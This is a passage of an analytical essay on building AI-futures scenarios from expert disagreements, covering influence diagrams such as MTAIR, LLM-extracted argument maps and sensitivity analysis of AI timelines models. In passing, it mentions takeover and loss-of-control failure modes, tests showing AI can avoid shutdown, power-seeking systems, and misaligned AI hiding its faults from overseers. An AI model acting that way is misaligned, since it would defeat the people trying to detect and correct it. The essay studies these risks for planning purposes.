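The other statement is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence, and they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's capabilities. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

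An axis running from slow to fast AI progress would miss much of this disagreement. The forecast in the first statement and the main argument of the second could both be right if AI replaces the best researchers in 2027 but most workplaces change only gradually. The two statements differ more sharply over how quickly a new capability changes the rest of the world. The sceptics in 2023 raised the same issue when they said deployment would lag behind invention.

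A planner could use the arrival of an AI that can replace top researchers as a signpost, and the lag between capability and effect as a scenario axis. If no such AI appears in 2027, the cause might be a technical obstacle or a deliberate slowdown, which have different implications for later years.

### Signposts from near-term cruxes, axes from long-run differences

This suggests using near-term cruxes as signposts, because they get answered while there is still time to react, and long-run differences as axes, because they stay open for the life of a plan.

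The mathematics question shows how quickly a near-term axis can go out of date. If a planner in 2024 had built scenarios for 2035 around whether AI would solve a famous mathematical problem by 2030, half of them would have been obsolete by the end of 2026. An axis about how quickly scientific discoveries change the economy would still be useful.

Near-term cruxes can also be better signposts than the 5 per cent figure implies. That figure describes people who already hold firm views, but a planner may be undecided between the camps. For such a planner, the important thing is how much more likely an event is on one view than on the other:

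odds after the event = odds before × P(event | concerned view) ÷ P(event | sceptical view)

The table treats each group's median as what its view predicts and assumes that the planner starts at 50 per cent for each view.

| Event by 2030 | Planner's confidence in the concerned view after "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds dangerous abilities | 96% | 43% |
| Developers try to disable a power-seeking system | 86% | 42% |
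| AI reliably writes long, bug-free programs | 48% | 54% |
| AI solves a famous mathematical problem | 33% | 53% |

A METR finding would be a powerful signpost for this planner, but the coding result would be almost useless. The coding result would matter more to the concerned participants, whose median forecast of catastrophe was 25 per cent if AI could write such code and 16 per cent if it could not. A question can therefore be a useful crux for an expert without helping someone choose between experts.

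The 96 per cent is too high to take literally. It depends on the assumption that the camp with the better forecasts for 2030 is also right about 2100, but in the 2022 tournament there was almost no relationship between early accuracy and long-term risk estimates. A METR finding might show only that the sceptics had underestimated how fast AI would improve. It is safer to attach a signpost to one end of a particular axis, such as fast capability growth, than to a camp's whole outlook.

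Long-run differences must be restated as claims about the world before they can become scenario axes, because "trusts theory" and "trusts precedent" describe forecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues identify several disagreements that are easier to use: how long AI will take to surpass people in every relevant way, how often it will develop dangerous goals, and how well society will respond. A ten-year plan can't use an axis that runs from 2045 to 2450, but planners can ask what each camp expects to see in 2036. One camp thinks AI might already be running much of the world's research by then, while the other thinks regulation, cautious customers and a lack of robots might still be limiting the use of equally capable systems.

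The division has exceptions. A ministry setting a two-year budget could reasonably use a near-term crux as an axis, because the crux may not be resolved until after the money is spent. Long-range axes also cover experts' own uncertainty, not only disputes between camps. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts and the experts' own uncertainty each accounted for roughly half of the variation in their panel's forecasts.

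### When nobody can observe the axis

A minister might object that describing an axis in 2026 is pointless if its two ends will look the same until 2060, because nobody could observe a difference to act on before then.

People can act sensibly on conditions they can't yet see. Suppose a ministry is about to sign a ten-year contract for AI services and can pay 10 per cent more for the right to cancel. If new capabilities quickly change how government works, the ministry will want to cancel within a few years. If the changes come slowly, the cheaper contract is better. The minister doesn't know which will happen, but can use a scenario for each to see what the right to cancel would be worth.

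The objection has more force after the contract is signed, because a right to cancel is of little use if the ministry can't tell when to use it. Each axis therefore needs at least one signpost that will appear before that right expires, with a threshold, a date for checking it and an agreed response. For the lag between capability and effect, officials could track how long a new AI ability takes to spread from a laboratory to ordinary firms. They could also track whether AI's performance on open-ended tasks is catching up with its performance on checkable ones.

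Some axes may have no reliable signpost. Tests can show that an AI system can avoid shutdown, but its goals may become clear only when it has a real opportunity to act on them. An axis without a signpost can still guide choices the ministry must make in advance, such as whether to start building safeguards that take five years to complete. If none of the ministry's present choices depends on it, planners should drop the axis, however strongly experts disagree about it.

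## Mapping disagreements as an influence diagram

A ranked list shows how each crux bears on the ultimate question, but a planner choosing two axes also needs to know how the cruxes bear on each other. In the adversarial collaboration, for example, a finding that AI models had dangerous abilities would probably make it more likely that developers would try to disable a power-seeking system and that superforecasters would raise their estimate of the risk. These three events appear on the list as separate cruxes, but one piece of news could largely answer all of them.

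An influence diagram shows these connections. Its nodes are uncertain quantities, decisions and outcomes, and an arrow from A to B means that A affects B, or at least that learning about A would change the probability of B. If each uncertain node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it, a planner can calculate how news about one node changes the probabilities of the others. Statisticians call this kind of diagram a Bayesian network when it has no decisions.

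### Three cruxes and one outcome

Here is an invented example with three yes-or-no cruxes.

- Fast takeoff (F) means that AI goes from human level to far beyond it within months. It has a probability of 30 per cent.
- Hard alignment (H) means that it is very difficult to make advanced AI do what its developers intend. It has a probability of 50 per cent, whether or not takeoff is fast.
- A usable warning (W) is an accident or test result that comes early enough for people to act on it. It has a probability of 20 per cent if takeoff is fast and 70 per cent if it is not.

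The probability of catastrophe (C) is 20 per cent if alignment is hard and there is a warning, 50 per cent if alignment is hard and there is no warning, and 2 per cent if alignment is not hard. The map looks like this:

F → W → C ← H

The missing arrows matter as much as the ones drawn. Omitting an arrow from F to C amounts to claiming that the speed of takeoff affects the risk only by changing the chance of a warning. Omitting arrows also reduces the number of probabilities needed. Describing every combination of four yes-or-no items would take 15, but this map needs only eight.

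The total probability of catastrophe follows in three steps:

P(W) = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.55

P(C | H) = 0.55 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.335

P(C) = 0.5 × 0.335 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.1775

The next table shows how far each crux would move that 17.75 per cent, and its value of information as a percentage of the maximum.

| Crux | Catastrophe if "yes" | Catastrophe if "no" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard alignment | 33.5% | 2% | 21.3% |
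| Usable warning | 11% | 26% | 4.1% |
| Fast takeoff | 23% | 15.5% | 0.8% |

A planner who saw only this table might keep all three, because it doesn't show that the speed of takeoff adds nothing once the planner knows whether there was a warning. On its own, fast takeoff scores about as well as the METR question did among the real sceptics. But the risk is 11 per cent after a warning and 26 per cent without one, at either speed, so a matrix with these two axes would have four scenarios but only two levels of risk. Learning both answers is worth 4.1 per cent of the maximum, the same as learning about the warning alone.

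Using both would also count one influence twice. If takeoff is fast and no warning comes, a planner who treated these as independent pieces of bad news and adjusted the odds for each would arrive at 33 per cent, when the correct figure is still 26 per cent.

Hard alignment and a usable warning work well together, because a warning matters only if alignment is hard. Learning both is worth 26.7 per cent of the maximum, slightly more than the sum of their separate scores. If alignment is easy, the risk is 2 per cent with or without a warning, so the map also suggests writing three stories instead of four.

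### Reading axes off a map

The example suggests some rules for planners who have drawn a map of their own cruxes.

1. Trace every path from a candidate to the outcome. Drop the candidate if it has none. If all its paths run through another candidate, keep only one of the two. The one nearer the outcome usually gives the sharper contrast in risk. The one further back may be better if it also affects something else the client cares about. A ministry that was worried about sudden mass unemployment could have good reason to keep fast takeoff, for instance.
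2. Look for a shared cause. If arrows run from one item to several high-scoring cruxes, that item may be a better axis than any of them.
3. Check that all the combinations could happen. Two items are independent if neither leads to the other and nothing leads to both. Fast takeoff and a usable warning fail this test, and they occur together with a probability of only 6 per cent.
4. Look for pairs whose arrows meet. The effect of one may then depend on the other, which gives a scenario writer more to work with than two separate effects.
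5. Keep the client's own decisions off the axes. Whether the ministry funds a testing laboratory is an option to try out in each scenario, even though it may well affect the chance of a warning.

An arrow doesn't show how strong an influence is. Planners need numbers for that. With a full quantitative model, they can rank the inputs by how much each contributes to variation in the result.

### Cottier and Shah's diagram

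The best-known maps of disagreement about AI risk began with *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019), which diagrams 15 disputed hypotheses, each worded as a question. Arrows marked "yes", "no" or "defer" connect the hypotheses to each other, to possible futures and to approaches to safety research. One question is whether the first artificial general intelligence will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. Answering "yes" supports the fear of a superintelligence that nobody can correct, while "no" allows for a future in which a broad collection of specialised AI services does the work.

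Cottier and Shah described the arrows as flows of evidence or "soft relations", not logical implications. They also left out important premises that AI safety researchers did not dispute, such as the claim that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any goal. This is sensible in a map of one community's disagreements, but a sceptic from outside that community might reject one of the missing premises, and the map has no place for that disagreement.

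### The MTAIR project

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project aimed to turn this diagram into a model that could hold probabilities and help with decisions. Its members published their first version as a series of posts in 2021, and Clarke, Cottier and colleagues (2022) brought the work together in a report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*. The team based the structure mainly on the literature and its own understanding, with feedback from other researchers.

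The team built the map in Analytica, a program for drawing influence diagrams that can also store a formula or probability behind each item. The two main types of node are variables, which each represent a single hypothesis or quantity, and modules, which open to reveal another diagram. Small squares stand for "and", "or" and "not". A node that matters in several places appears elsewhere as a linked copy, called an alias, to show that it is the same uncertainty. *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, a case study by Analytica's makers, explains that blue marks debated propositions, green marks research agendas and red marks catastrophes.

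The modules run roughly from background beliefs to outcomes. The project calls the very capable AI at the centre of the map "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI).

| Module | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Analogies and general priors | What human evolution and other precedents suggest about machine intelligence |
| Paths to HLMI | How and when people might build it, given progress in hardware and algorithms |
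| Takeoff and discontinuities | How fast AI's abilities and the economy would then grow |
| Learned optimisation | Whether training might produce systems with objectives of their own |
| Safety agendas | Which research programmes could make the systems safer |
| Failure modes | How a takeover or a gradual loss of control could come about |

The takeoff module, which Martin and Eth (2021) describe in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, shows how the map connects a premise to an outcome. The chain can begin with whether HLMI will act as an agent. If it does, it is more likely to try to modify itself or design its successors. Whether it could succeed at either is a separate dispute, and the answer partly determines how fast takeoff could be. The module then sorts possible takeoffs by whether there is an intelligence explosion, whether progress jumps suddenly around HLMI, how fast the economy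 grows, and whether many systems or only a few have the new capabilities.

These answers affect the failure modes, which *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* (Cottier, Eth and Martin, 2021) calls the model's principal outputs. In the map, developers can avoid misaligned HLMI by aligning it in advance or by correcting it as they go, but a sudden jump in capability leaves less time for correction. If both fail, one system or a coalition of systems might gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world and cause a catastrophe. In another failure mode, humanity loses control gradually without any system gaining such an advantage.

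A planner can use the takeoff module to check existing scenarios. The module contains questions similar to CFG's two axes, the speed of progress and the concentration of development, and the answers to these questions depend on one another. If very fast progress tends to leave one developer far ahead, the quadrant with fast progress and many equal competitors is less plausible than the others. CFG's axes may still be a good choice, but the scenario writers would need to explain how the world in that quadrant could arise.

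### How far the probabilities got

The MTAIR team planned to ask experts for probabilities and calculate the chance of each catastrophe by running the model many times with random draws. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* (Manheim, 2021) explains that the team first wanted to find out how the experts understood the main concepts, because experts who disagree about what a term means will answer different questions.

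They tried pile sorting, a method from anthropology and sociology. An expert gets a set of cards with terms from AI safety, groups them in any way that seems useful, adds missing terms, and explains the choices aloud. Comparing the piles can show that two people divide up the subject differently. At that point the team had tested the method only on themselves, and Manheim acknowledged that they had not found a clear way to summarise the results apart from long qualitative discussion.

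The 2022 report describes software that *can* incorporate probability estimates. According to Analytica, some members of the group then tried to quantify selected parts of the analysis.

The main published result of that effort is *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which does contain experts' probabilities, but for a much simpler argument. It uses a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who broke the risk from power-seeking AI into six statements. The first is that people will be able to build such systems by 2070, and the last is that a takeover by them would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives about 5 per cent. The model also includes the probabilities of other researchers, whom Open Philanthropy had asked to review the report. The reviewers' median is 9.15 per cent, but their individual estimates differ greatly.

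The experts' probabilities covered a chain of six steps, and Open Philanthropy, not MTAIR, had collected them. MTAIR's full map seems never to have included any. A planner can therefore use the map to see which cruxes may overlap, but not which matter most.

Even with the numbers, the map might not have produced a better forecast. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend combining a causal map from hazards to harms with an estimate of how likely and how severe each path is. In an online discussion of a detailed model of this kind, one critic guessed that asking cybersecurity experts for the overall risk would be more accurate. Jakub Krys replied that the team's workshops favoured narrower questions, but that whether the answers could be reliably combined was a separate question. Planners choosing axes don't need to settle this, because even an accurate direct estimate of the overall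 risk doesn't show which cruxes overlap.

Mapping disagreements has helped settle at least one practical dispute. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a long argument about what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. After a shared model focused the discussion on specific assumptions and options, 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan. But agreeing on what to do with structures that everyone could inspect is much easier than agreeing about AI systems that don't exist yet.

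### How a map misleads

Readers soon noticed that Cottier and Shah's diagram had no node for when advanced AI would arrive and did not cover deliberate misuse. It also left out whether AI developers will be careful without being forced to. That question has a large effect on whether people can correct problems as they go, and Shah was more optimistic about it than many other researchers. One of the two authors agreed that it was a real crux and said that personal interest had partly determined the diagram's scope. A planner who took axes only from this diagram would miss company behaviour, which is probably easier for a government to influence than anything in the diagram.

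Arrows can also be left out to limit clutter. When a reader suggested a different arrow, an author replied that the connection wasn't strong enough to fit the diagram's "clutter budget". In a Bayesian network, however, a missing arrow means that one item has no direct effect on another. Anyone who adds numbers to somebody else's diagram therefore has to find out which missing arrows mean there is no direct effect and which were omitted to keep the diagram readable.

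A map also reflects its author's framing. Some of Carlsmith's reviewers were reluctant to accept the division into six statements, so the model has blanks where their numbers should be. Researchers who discussed the model at a workshop found that one step, in which AI causes a trillion dollars of damage while taking over, made little sense in some scenarios, such as one where an AI gains power legally because people keep giving it more responsibility. They also thought the six-step structure made survival look too easy, though they did not want to replace it with one that was equally biased toward pessimism.

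The framing also affects how uncertainty changes the result. As the modellers allowed for more uncertainty about each of Carlsmith's six probabilities, the median result fell from 5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent, but the average hardly moved. The median fell because multiplying six very uncertain numbers gives many tiny results and a few large ones. If the map instead lists six problems that people must solve to survive, the same uncertainty makes catastrophe look more likely. Planners who compare maps with different framings should therefore compare averages.

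The hardest problem is that the camps may disagree about which arrows belong on the map. Suppose a second group of experts objects to the invented map because badly aligned systems would hide their faults. They add an arrow from H to W and halve the chance of a warning if alignment is hard, leaving every other number unchanged. The total risk rises from 17.75 to 21.9 per cent. The warning also becomes a much stronger crux, since a usable warning would now lower the forecast to 8 per cent and the absence of one would raise it to 32 per cent.

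The new, disputed arrow also makes takeoff speed an informative crux when no warning has come. On the original map, knowing the speed did not change the planner's estimate of the risk in that case. On the new one, the risk without a warning is 27 per cent if takeoff was fast and 35 per cent if it was slow. Fast takeoff now looks like relatively good news because it offers an innocent explanation for the missing warning. After a slow takeoff, the more likely explanation is that the systems are hiding something.

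Averaging the two groups' numbers would hide all this. A planner should draw both maps, see which axes work on each, and also treat the disputed arrow as a crux. Here, that crux would be whether a badly aligned system would show its faults in time.

People may not even break the world into the same variables. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes a hypothetical person who thinks in terms of "institutional competence" and so sees two questions about government responses as nearly the same. Another person treats a government's performance in each crisis separately and considers both questions essential. The post suggests asking each person to forecast with the other's diagram, which shows whether they disagree about the numbers or the structure.

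The arrows in MTAIR are also easy to misread because they show evidence, not necessarily causes. A minister who reads every arrow as a cause might try to reduce the risk by suppressing a warning sign.

### Maps drawn by language models

MTAIR took a team of researchers many months, and most of the labour went into reading. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, a master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, Meyer (2025) tried to have language models do the reading. In Meyer's system, AMTAIR, a language model first extracts the argument's structure from a text and writes it in a notation called ArgDown. A person can check this structure before a second step turns it into questions about probabilities and adds the answers. The software then displays the result, in a format Meyer calls BayesDown, as a Bayesian network.

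Meyer started with a textbook puzzle about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, then moved on to Carlsmith's report and compared the result with the MTAIR project's version and with maps people extracted by hand. This is a reasonable first test but an easy one, because Carlsmith had already separated the argument into numbered premises with probabilities. Most experts' writing is far less orderly. The results also can't be checked against a single correct map, an idea Meyer calls a "chimera", since careful readers can legitimately map the same text in different ways.

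*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) draws on much messier material. Its September 2026 version covers 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which scientists, executives and writers talk at length about technology. Two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, and a third combined the results. The models labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal belief, a definition or a value. For 76 per cent of the conclusions, they also had to fill in premises that the speaker had left unstated. Two human reviewers checked a sample of 200 chains of reasoning and had no reservations about 196 of them.

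The models then paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions and identified where the reasoning diverged. They classed a difference as "derivative" if it would disappear once the speakers settled another one, and as a "root" otherwise. The same distinction makes fast takeoff redundant in the invented example. On existential risk, the models found 19,499 differences, about a third of them derivative.

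One comparison pairs Yann LeCun, who thinks the risks are manageable, with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. The models identified seven differences between them. Four depended on a fifth, whether AI's abilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The other two were whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure, and whether the historical pattern of finding countermeasures to new technologies applies when recovery is impossible. A planner could use gradualness and recoverability as a decent pair of axes.

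Across all pairs that disagreed about existential risk, beliefs about causes made up 40 per cent of the roots, forecasts 26 per cent and values only 11 per cent. In the debate about jobs, forecasts made up 48 per cent. Koçak and colleagues note that the adversarial collaboration reached a similar conclusion about existential risk.

They then summarise each debate as a single axis. The existential risk axis is whether AI is a designed object that its makers can predict or something whose abilities emerge beyond their foresight. The jobs axis is whether history remains a good guide or AI breaks the pattern by which new work has replaced old. The jobs axis could go almost directly into a set of scenarios. The existential risk axis is closer to a difference in outlook, so a planner would have to restate it as something observable, such as how often new models surprise the people who trained them.

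However, the researchers wrote these axes. Models grouped the arguments on each side, but people matched the two sides' arguments and decided which underlying questions they shared. The sample also reflects one host's choice of guests. It runs from April 2018 to March 2026, so some pairs of speakers may disagree partly because one had seen much more capable AI than the other. A language model, not the speaker, judged whether settling one point would settle another.

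Planners can correct for that last weakness with fairly little effort by having a model draw a map from each expert's published interviews and articles, then asking the expert which nodes and arrows are wrong. Most people find it easier to correct a flawed map than to draw their own, and each correction to an arrow gives the planner information that a list of scores would have missed.

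## Ranking uncertainties with quantitative AI models

Planners need a quantitative model to measure the strength of the influences shown on a disagreement map. Such a model is a set of equations that calculates an output, such as the year in which AI will take over coding, from a set of assumptions. In a sensitivity analysis, planners vary these assumptions and rank them by how much they change the output. The highest-ranked assumptions are candidates for scenario axes.

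### One input at a time

The simplest method is to vary one input from a low value to a high one while holding the others at their best guesses. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published a model small enough to test this way by hand. It forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

The model starts from *u*, the number of times faster that engineers code with AI than without it. AI's contribution is *u* − 1, and the model assumes that this doubles every *d* months until the speed-up reaches *A*, the level that corresponds to an Automated Coder:

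months to wait = *d* × log₂[(*A* − 1) ÷ (*u* − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, estimates that *u* is 2, *d* is 5 and *A* is 20. AI's contribution then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months.

| Input | Values tried | Months until the Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up today (*u*) | 4 / 1.04 | 13 / 44 |
| Doubling time (*d*) | 3.5 / 7 months | 15 / 30 |
| Speed-up at the milestone (*A*) | 20 / 32 | 21 / 25 |

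The speed-up of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, and 1.04 comes from a METR study whose results METR considers too low. The doubling time of 3.5 months also comes from staff surveys, and 32 is the median in the project's full model. The doubling time of 7 months is invented to give *d* a range on both sides of Kokotajlo's estimate.

The date depends most on today's speed-up and hardly at all on the definition of the milestone. But the table doesn't show the effect of changing two inputs together. A low speed-up alone adds 23 months to the wait, and a slow doubling time alone adds 8.5. Together they give a wait of 62 months, rather than the 53 you would get by adding the two effects, because each of the extra doublings also takes longer.

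### First-order and total indices

Variance-based methods let all the inputs vary at once. The first-order index of an input X is the share of the variation in the output Y that X explains by itself:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)

To calculate the index, an analyst fixes X at one value, averages the output over all the other inputs, then repeats this for other values of X. The more the average varies, the higher the index. The index is the share of the output's variance that one can expect to eliminate by learning X, so it resembles the value of information, with variance in place of a logarithmic score.

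The total index also counts the effects that X has in combination with other inputs. The analyst fixes everything except X, measures how much the output still varies, and averages the result over the possible values of the other inputs:

Sᴛ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except X)] ÷ Var(Y)

An extreme example shows why planners need both first-order and total indices. Suppose Y = X₁ · X₂, and each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal chance. Once X₁ is known, Y is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, so its average is zero whatever X₁ is. The first-order index of X₁ is therefore 0, and by symmetry so is that of X₂. But if either input is fixed, changing the other flips the sign of Y, so both total indices are 1. A planner who looked only at first-order indices would discard both inputs, even though together they fully determine Y.

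Planners can safely leave an input out of the scenarios if its total index is near zero. An input with a high first-order index can work as an axis by itself. If an input has a low first-order index but a high total index, planners should find the input it interacts with and consider using the two as a pair.

The next table gives the indices for the coding model, assuming that *u* and *d* are each equally likely to take either value in the table above and that *A* stays at 20. It then shows the indices recalculated with a lowest speed-up of 1.7, an estimate for AI research work as a whole that Kokotajlo also considered.

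| Lowest speed-up today | Speed-up today: first-order / total | Doubling time: first-order / total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 67% / 74% | 26% / 33% |
| 1.7 | 40% / 44% | 56% / 60% |

Changing one end of one range reverses the ranking, so planners should publish their ranges alongside it and explain where each came from. The second row is probably the better guide here. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. That estimate covers AI progress as a whole, but it would be very odd if AI had contributed that much while speeding up coding by only 4 per cent.

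### Variation between and within experts

The indices above do not show whether an input scores highly because experts disagree about it or because none of them knows. If several experts each supply their own distributions for the inputs, a planner can run the model separately for each expert and split the variance of the pooled results:

Var(Y) = variance of the experts' mean predictions + average variance within each expert's own predictions

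If Y is a yes-or-no event, each expert's mean prediction is a probability, and this becomes the identity used earlier to separate disagreement from shared uncertainty for the experts at 5 and 95 per cent.

Suppose the number of years until AI does most office work is the time needed to invent a capable system plus the time firms take to adopt it. Two experts expect invention to take 10 years, with a standard deviation of 6. One expects adoption to take 2 years and the other expects 8, each with a standard deviation of 1. The variance is 36 for invention and 10 for adoption, and 9 of adoption's 10 comes from the difference between the experts.

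| Input | Share of all variation | Share of the variation between experts |
|---|---|---|
| Time to invention | 78% | 0% |
| Time to adoption | 22% | 100% |

An ordinary sensitivity analysis would rank invention first, but the experts disagree only about adoption. The first part of the split is therefore the one to use for choosing axes that represent disputes. The second part still matters to anyone whose decision depends on when the invention arrives.

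In a larger model, planners can find the inputs behind a dispute by giving all the experts the same distribution for one input and checking how far their mean predictions converge. They then restore the original distributions and try the next input.

Experts can also disagree but have the same mean date, as when one is sure of 2040 and another is split evenly between 2030 and 2050. Some runs of a model may never reach the milestone, which leaves the mean date undefined. Planners can deal with both problems by using the probability of reaching the milestone by each of a few particular years as the model's output.

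### What the published models found

Tom Davidson's model is now mainly of historical interest, but it came with an unusually clear ranking of its inputs. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Davidson asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to all of them. The model measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Davidson moved each input from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed, and listed the seven most important.

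The effective compute needed to train AGI ranked first. The gap between that and the compute needed for AI that can do 20 per cent of the tasks ranked second. Davidson's best guess was that AGI would need 10,000 times as much, but anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible. The third and fourth inputs were how much less efficient research becomes when more people work on it in parallel, and how much software improves for each increase in research.

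Epoch AI, which programmed the model, describes this ranking in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* as the result of a "superficial" sensitivity analysis. One weakness is that the top two inputs are connected. If AGI needs only 1,000 times more effective compute than today's largest system, the gap can't be 10,000, so changing one input while holding the other fixed may produce an impossible combination. The standard indices have a similar weakness because they assume inputs are independent.

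Davidson also ran the model 10,000 times with correlated random inputs. The median run took 2.9 years to go from 20 to 100 per cent, and the middle 80 per cent of runs took between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median date for full automation was 2043. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ operations, that date moved to 2034 and the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years.

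Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) adds a fuller account of the economy. Investment buys effective compute, which determines how many tasks AI can automate, and automation raises output, some of which funds more investment. Users can change inputs such as the returns to research, the cost of expanding quickly, and how far AI and human work depend on each other. The paper encourages researchers to run their own sensitivity tests but warns that there is very little evidence for the values of many key inputs. A planner can use GATE to rank uncertainties, but the ranking will depend heavily on the input ranges the planner chooses.

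METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight inputs to forecast when AI will be able to do 99 per cent of AI research and development. Its sensitivity analysis fixes one input at a time and lets the others vary at random, much like a first-order index but with medians. The two inputs that delay the date most are the exponent that governs how quickly software improvements become harder to find (range 0.3 to 1) and the efficiency gain AI needs to go from automating half of the work to 73 per cent of it (range about 4.5-fold to 67-fold).

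The relative importance of labour and compute has little effect on METR's date, though it might seem an obvious axis, because both grow quickly in the model. METR also concludes that delaying the milestone beyond 2036 would take high values of both leading inputs, an interaction that a first-order ranking would understate.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is much more detailed, with 33 inputs. Its original version extrapolated AI's time horizon, the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human. The most important input for the predicted date of the Automated Coder was whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. According to METR, changing this input alone could move the date from 2028 to 2049.

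For the time between the Automated Coder and superintelligence, the leading input is instead how quickly AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments, improves with more effective compute. According to the AI Futures Project, the three authors' median estimates for this input in August 2026 were 2.3, 2.69 and 3. They were closer on how much better the best human researchers' taste is than the median researcher's, with estimates between 4 and 4.35. The rate of improvement in research taste is therefore both influential and disputed, although three colleagues are a very small sample.

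Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* concentrates on whether AI progress would keep accelerating once AI did the research. In a simple version of the argument, the answer depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. If AI does all the work, doubling its efficiency doubles the speed of research. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort, so

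time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2

At Davidson's estimate of 1.25 for *r*, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last, so progress accelerates. At 0.8, each takes 19 per cent longer, so progress slows. Whether *r* is above or below 1 matters more to a scenario writer than its exact value, because scenarios at 1.5 and 3 would differ in speed but otherwise be much the same.

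Forethought compared the pace of software progress in several areas of computing with growth in the number of researchers. It found that software was probably improving faster, which suggests an *r* above 1. The AI Futures Project based its estimate on research taste instead. If only taste improved, each doubling in its median case would take 20 per cent longer than the last, though doublings got faster in 38 per cent of its simulations. The two groups' central estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, partly because they modelled different quantities.

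### The AI 2027 model and its critics

That difference illustrates the main objection to ranking axes with models. A model's equations may matter more than the numbers put into them, and a sensitivity analysis that varies only the numbers would not show this.

Critics raised the objection in 2025 against the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's widely read scenario. The model forecast a "superhuman coder", which is similar to the Automated Coder but somewhat more capable. It gave a large weight to a version in which each doubling of the time horizon took 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes five months, the next two take 4.5 and 4.05 months, and infinitely many doublings take only 50 months in total. Under this version, AI could then do tasks of any length within about four years, however short its time horizon is today.

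Suppose the target is 10 doublings away, or 14 if today's time horizon is 16 times shorter. If every doubling takes five months, reaching the target takes 50 or 70 months. If each doubling is faster than the last, it takes 33 or 39. The 16-fold difference in today's time horizon therefore changes the forecast by 20 months with constant doubling times, but by only six with shrinking ones. One critic who tested the model's code found that changing AI's current capabilities hardly changed the forecast, because the accelerating curve kept the results within a narrow range.

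The authors accepted some of the criticism and paid another critic a $500 bounty for finding problems. They agreed they should have explained that even the "exponential" version accelerated once AI began to help with research. But when the same critic said the model was too complicated, one author replied that it was important to make a best guess about every relevant factor.

Their own revision later that year supports the critics' main point. With median inputs and accelerating time horizons, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

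| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| A smaller effect from AI that helps with research before the milestone | 2 years |
| Counting computing power for experiments as an input to progress | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| New estimates for other inputs | 1 year |

About three of the five years came from changes to the equations, although part of that was due to a programming error. In the same update, Kokotajlo wrote that disputes about how to build the model mattered more for takeoff at that stage than evidence about its inputs.

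New measurements can still change a forecast a great deal. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, the project moved its forecast for AI able to replace the best human researchers to 2027, mainly because of METR's estimate for Anthropic. Even Kokotajlo, who had expected such AI soonest, had previously given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

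### Treating structure as an input

Planners can partly answer the objection by treating the choice of equations as an input. They list a few plausible sets of equations, give each a probability, and pick one at random at the start of every run before drawing its numerical inputs. The choice of equations then has a first-order index like any other input.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was in 2029 if time-horizon growth accelerated and about five years later, in 2034, if it was exponential. Suppose these are also the means, both versions have a standard deviation of three years, and a planner considers them equally likely. The difference between the means then adds 6.25 to the variance of 9 within each version. The choice between accelerating and exponential growth therefore explains 6.25 ÷ 15.25, or 41 per cent, of the total variance. If the planner gave one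 version an 80 per cent chance, that share would fall to 31 per cent.

Whether an uncertainty concerns a model's structure or its numbers often depends on how the model is written. In the AI Futures Model, a single number determines whether growth is exponential or accelerating, even though the two look like rival theories. To make that number an axis, planners would have to restate it as a question about the world, such as whether AI that can do a day's work can learn to do a month's work relatively easily.

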